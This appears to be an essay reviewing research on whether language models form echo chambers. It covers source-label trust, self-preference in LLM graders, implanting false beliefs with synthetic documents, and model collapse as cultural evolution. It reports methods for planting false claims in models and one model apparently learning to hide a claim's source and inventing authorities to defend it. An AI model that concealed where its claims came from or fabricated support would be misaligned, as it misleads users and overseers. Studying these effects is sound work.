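An echo chamber requires its members to trust outsiders less than each other, and ordinary pretraining has no explicit rule for this. *The SMeL Test* (2025), a test of media literacy for language models, notes that developers pretrain models on documents without information about where they came from. Models therefore have to tell sources apart mainly by superficial stylistic features. Developers may include more text from some sources than from others, but the penalty for a wrong prediction does not depend on who wrote the text.

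The penalty even favours contrary evidence. If a network gives the correct next word a probability of $p$, training pushes up its score for that word with a strength proportional to

$$1-p.$$

The correction to the word's score is $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gave the word, so it is 0.99 when $p=0.01$ and 0.1 when $p=0.9$. Text that contradicts what the model has learned therefore produces a larger correction than text that agrees with it. In O'Connor and Weatherall's model of mistrust among researchers, by contrast, one person's evidence has less effect on another the more the two disagree.

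Unequal trust can still develop indirectly. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) replaced the names of famous people with random aliases, such as "xyz" for Cleopatra. They fine-tuned Pythia, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, on questions about these aliases and on definitions that said who each alias was. Each definition began with one of two random letter strings that served as source labels. Definitions with one label always agreed with the answers to the questions, while those with the other never did.

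The researchers then trained the model on new definitions, some with each label, but without questions. When they tested it on questions about the new aliases, it did better on aliases whose definitions had the reliable label. The labels were meaningless strings, so the model must have learned the difference from the earlier training. The effect was small but consistent over 20 runs with different aliases and labels. The researchers also found the same effect in several other language models and in an image classifier, and it was stronger in larger models.

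In one variation, which more closely resembles an echo chamber, the labels were right 95 percent of the time. The model absorbed false definitions with the reliable label more than true definitions with the unreliable label. It relied on the source even when the source contradicted other training data.

Another result does not fit an echo chamber. Krasheninnikov and colleagues included definitions with a third label that the model had never seen. When they asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better with this label than with the one that had always been reliable. People in an echo chamber, by contrast, distrust unfamiliar sources. The researchers could not explain the result, which did not occur when they trained the model on all the data together.

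The researchers also don't know what causes the main effect. One possibility is that the first stage of training leaves the network in a state where learning a reliably labelled definition also improves its answers to related questions. Measurements of how the two kinds of training step align support this. Another possibility is that the model stores definitions with different labels in different places and later retrieves only one kind. But in the standard version of the experiment, the researchers could not read the label from the model's internal activity as it answered, so the model is unlikely to be deliberately checking the source. A third possibility is that the model has learned that the labels mean something like "is" and "is not".

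It is uncertain how much this matters with realistic documents. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 on 40,000 synthetic documents that presented a false claim as true, such as that people normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. The model adopted the claim equally firmly whether the documents cited well-known people and institutions, invented ones or none. On some tests, it adopted the claim somewhat less firmly when the researchers replaced technical language with everyday words.

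The two experiments do not necessarily conflict. In Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiment, the model could learn from the training data how reliable the labels were, whereas Slocum and colleagues only changed how credible the sources looked. Credibility may also have mattered little with 40,000 documents repeating the same claim.

If models do learn to rely more on sources that agree with the rest of their data, a feedback loop could lead them to rely on the wrong ones. If machine-written pages repeated a popular mistake and outnumbered accurate pages, sites that repeat the mistake would seem more reliable than sites that correct it. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that conspiracy theories and common misunderstandings could mislead models in this way. Nguyen's teenager makes the same kind of mistake when she checks outsiders against what she has already learned. No one has shown that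 models trained in a feedback loop make this mistake.

### Do models favour machine-written text?

Models can also treat sources unequally when they grade or rank text. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 judge news summaries that they, other models and people had written. The models tended to prefer their own summaries. GPT-4 also recognised its own text almost three-quarters of the time. Fine-tuning models to recognise their own text better increased their preference for it.

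This suggests that recognition causes the preference, but both could have a simpler cause. A model's own text is usually more predictable to it than other text, and it may rate text higher because it is predictable. Goel and colleagues found that graders give higher marks to models with errors similar to their own, which also fits an explanation based on similarity that requires no sense of self.

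Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, found a more general preference for machine-written text. They asked several models to choose between two products, scientific papers or films, one described by a person and the other by a language model. The models chose the option with the machine-written description more often than human raters did. The comparison with people helps test whether the machine-written descriptions were simply better, but it doesn't rule this out, because the models may have noticed useful information that the raters overlooked.

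Search systems can have a similar bias. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2024) found in *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content* that search systems based on neural networks tended to rank machine-written passages above human-written ones with the same meaning.

These preferences depend on a text's wording, not on who wrote it, so a person who writes like a chatbot would benefit too. But the effect on a training set could be much the same as that of a bias against human writers. Suppose machine text makes up 24 percent of a crawl, and a filter keeps 60 percent of the machine-written pages but only 40 percent of the human-written ones. The share of machine text rises to 32 percent, even though nobody decided to exclude human writers.

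Selecting a model's output by an outside standard can do more harm than selecting it by the model's own probabilities. In Le's experiments with Darwin's text, one filter kept the half of the output that was most probable according to the model itself. After 12 generations, 24 percent of the rare words remained, compared with 20 percent when a filter kept a random half. Only 2 percent remained when a filter kept the half that was most probable according to a separate sample of Darwin's own writing, because that filter favoured typical sentences. Le compares such filters to conformist copying, in which people copy whatever is most common.

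### Do models resist counter-evidence?

People in an echo chamber keep their beliefs when outsiders challenge them. Slocum and colleagues tested whether false claims that a model has learned from synthetic documents also persist when challenged. They implanted 24 such claims, one at a time, and challenged the models in several ways. In one test, they used the prompt to tell the model that its recent training had included something false and to reason from first principles. In another, a second language model argued against the claim over four turns.

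Most of the claims held up when challenged, and the models' replies often defended them with details from the synthetic documents. Telling a reasoning model to think for longer made almost no difference. Claims that contradicted basic knowledge held up less well. For example, a model that had learned a false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to find the errors in a text.

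In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) found that when a claim appeared only in the prompt, the model used it in its answers but often abandoned it when challenged. They tried to strengthen such beliefs by training a small model, Qwen3-8B, to treat any claim inside a special marker as true. Before training, the model acted on new claims without mentioning the marker 9 percent of the time on simple questions. After training on 10,000 other claims, it did so 86 percent of the time.

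The resulting beliefs were still weaker under pressure than beliefs the researchers had trained in one at a time. Sutradhar and Roger also warn that their measure is harder to trust because an extra training stage rewarded the model for not mentioning the marker. The model may only have learned to hide where the claim came from.

In one example, the model invented authorities to support a false claim and dismissed the truth as outdated. This resembles how people in echo chambers explain disagreement. But the training documents were written as though their claims were true, so the model may have been imitating their style.

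A model can resist correction without being in an echo chamber. A model that has correctly learned that cakes bake at 350°F should also keep giving that answer when someone argues against it. Thousands of documents supported the false claim, and the model had no independent way to check them. It behaved more like someone who has read the same mistake in every cookbook than like someone who distrusts bakers. The challenges also took place in conversation, which does not change a model's weights, so they do not show how much contrary training data would be needed to remove the claim.

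Other experiments test whether models give way too easily. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) gave models a wrong answer and told them how reliable its source was. When the stated reliability rose from 20 to 90 percent, a Gemma model went from following the wrong answer 1.3 percent of the time to 58.6 percent. A Claude model went from 2.6 to 20.3 percent, while GPT-5.4 changed comparatively little. Following a source that is supposedly right 90 percent of the time can be sensible, so these results do not show that the models were gullible.

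*How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) provides clearer evidence of misplaced trust. It tested Gemma and Qwen models on multiple-choice questions, with advice from a source described as right 0 percent of the time. Any answer that source recommends must be wrong, so its probability should fall to zero. Both models instead moved towards the recommended answer, which is the opposite of discounting a distrusted outsider.

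However, models do not treat all named sources alike. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) describes work by Khan and colleagues, who found that models systematically prefer some sources to others, and that these preferences also depend on how the researchers present the sources. It also cites evidence that models can adjust their trust in a source based on its past performance. Both behaviors could in principle support an echo chamber, but the experiments do not show models rejecting outsiders as a class or becoming more confident because outsiders disagree.

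### Is cultural transmission a better comparison?

*Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) compares model collapse with the way languages and skills pass from one generation of people to the next. It draws on the theory of iterated learning, in which each person in a chain learns from the previous person's output. In experiments with such chains, languages become simpler because regular patterns are easier to learn. They can become too simple to express much unless people also have to use them to communicate, which preserves enough distinctions to keep them useful.

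Guo, Wu and Yiu tested whether language models behave similarly by running a ten-generation loop with LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B. In each generation, they fine-tuned the original model on 50,000 passages written by the previous generation's model. In English, the share of regular verb forms rose from 62 to 87 percent. Rare irregular forms such as "wrung" were replaced by forms such as "wringed" by the third generation, while the common form "went" mostly survived. Rhetorical questions and other constructions that depend on context disappeared after about four generations on average, compared with nearly nine for basic sentence structures.

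Their main test measured how closely similarities in meaning matched similarities in grammar. For example, "Mary gave a book to John" and "The teacher gave a prize to the student" are similar in both. The theory predicted that this match would first improve, as the language became more regular, and then decline. For LLaMA-2, the score rose from 0.41 to 0.47 by the third generation and fell to 0.31 by the tenth. When a larger model selected the 70 percent of passages that communicated their content best, the score was still 0.48 in the tenth generation. Selecting 70 percent at random made little difference.

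The results fit the theory, but some of the evidence is weaker than the researchers suggest. They repeated the experiment with very regular starting text to check that the early rise did not come only from removing irregularities. In that test, the score rose only from 0.52 to 0.54 before falling. Other theories of verified data would also predict the benefit of selecting useful passages, since the larger model adds outside information.

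The Zipf exponent is also hard to interpret. It describes how steeply frequency falls from common to rare words, so a lower value would normally mean that word frequencies had become more even. Guo, Wu and Yiu instead treat a fall from 1.07 to 0.82 as evidence that rare words disappeared.

Le's comparison with cultural transmission gives more precise predictions. It uses the idea of neutral drift from population genetics, where a small population loses rare variants by chance and migrants can bring them back. In a training loop, fresh human text corresponds to the migrants. Le predicted from word frequencies alone how many rare words the simple word-prediction models would retain, and the predictions were within 3 percentage points of the results in every generation.

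Predictions based on drift were less accurate for OPT-125M, a pretrained language model. They implied that 67 percent of the original rare words would disappear after ten generations without fresh text, but only 41 percent did. Le thinks the pretrained weights probably supplied the missing words, because every generation started from those weights.

Le also considers a changing world, where a faithful copy can be out of date. In Alan Rogers' 1988 model of social learning, people can pay to find the correct answer or copy someone else for free. Suppose a correct answer is worth 10 euros and finding it costs 3 euros. People who find it themselves gain 7 euros, so copying spreads until copied answers are right only 70 percent of the time. Copiers then also gain 7 euros on average, and the population is no better off than if nobody had copied.

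Le applies this idea to people who ask a model instead of investigating, and whose writing then trains the next model. The harder it is to find things out, the less reliable the model can become before people stop using it. This account doesn't require anyone to distrust outsiders or belong to a group. It explains better than the echo chamber comparison why knowledge disappears or goes out of date, but it doesn't explain why someone would reject good evidence.

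### Does a model have beliefs to insulate?

Some researchers would reject the comparison with insulated belief. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, argue that language models complete patterns in text and form no beliefs about the world. They describe text generation as a random walk through a network of words, in which the model chooses each step according to learned probabilities. The same process produces both true and false sentences. A model that keeps repeating a claim has a stable distribution of words, which in their view is not a belief.

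They use the term "epistemia" for when plausible language replaces judging evidence. A person who reads a fluent answer feels informed without having compared any sources. On this view, only the people who use the model can be in a bubble or echo chamber.

In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) define an epistemic AI agent by what it does. It is a system that pursues goals, such as acquiring knowledge, without continuous human help and changes the information available to others. They leave open whether such a system has justified beliefs, because they think its effects matter more for ethics and safety. Their definition avoids the dispute about belief, so it does not answer Quattrociocchi and colleagues.

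Slocum and colleagues offer a more testable version. They count a claim as deeply believed if the model applies it to related problems, maintains it when challenged and represents it internally much as it represents true statements. To check the third criterion, they trained a simple classifier to tell true statements from false ones using the model's internal activity. The classifier also worked on other sets of simple statements, and it classified most of the implanted claims as true.

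The model's internal activity differs between true and false statements, which is evidence against the strongest version of Quattrociocchi and colleagues' argument but does not prove that the model has beliefs. Slocum and colleagues found that a stricter classifier relied partly on how normal or expected a statement seemed, so the difference may partly reflect what is typical in the training data.

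The dispute matters for responsibility, because Nguyen can ask whether a teenager is to blame for her beliefs, but the question makes little sense for a system without beliefs. It matters less for repair. Whatever developers call the problem, they can measure which facts are missing, whether a model learns less from certain sources and how much contrary data it takes to correct it.

### How well each part of the comparison fits

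| Feature of the account | Counterpart in a model | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant sources are missing (bubble) | Rare items are missing from the training data | Many training loops lose rare words and facts | Close match |
| Missing information bursts the bubble | Developers add real data | Fresh text prevents loss; theory predicts quick repair in simple models | Plausible, but untested in large collapsed models |
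| A bubble damages standards of inference | The model gets worse at using new information | Some models stopped following instructions late in a loop | Possible; no test of lasting damage |
| Members trust insiders more than outsiders (echo chamber) | The model learns more from some sources, or prefers machine-written text | Effects of source labels in small experiments; biased graders and search systems | Partial match; no general distrust of outsiders |
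| Members resist contrary evidence | Implanted claims survive arguments | Most plausible false claims survived; other models followed advice from useless sources | Partial match; distrust is not the cause shown |
| Disagreement strengthens the belief | Contrary evidence makes the model more confident | None in these experiments | No known counterpart |
| Beliefs protect a person's standing in a group | None | Models have no standing to protect | Does not apply |
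| A social epistemic reboot | Retraining from scratch | Models retrained from scratch on synthetic data still declined | Works only if the data change too |
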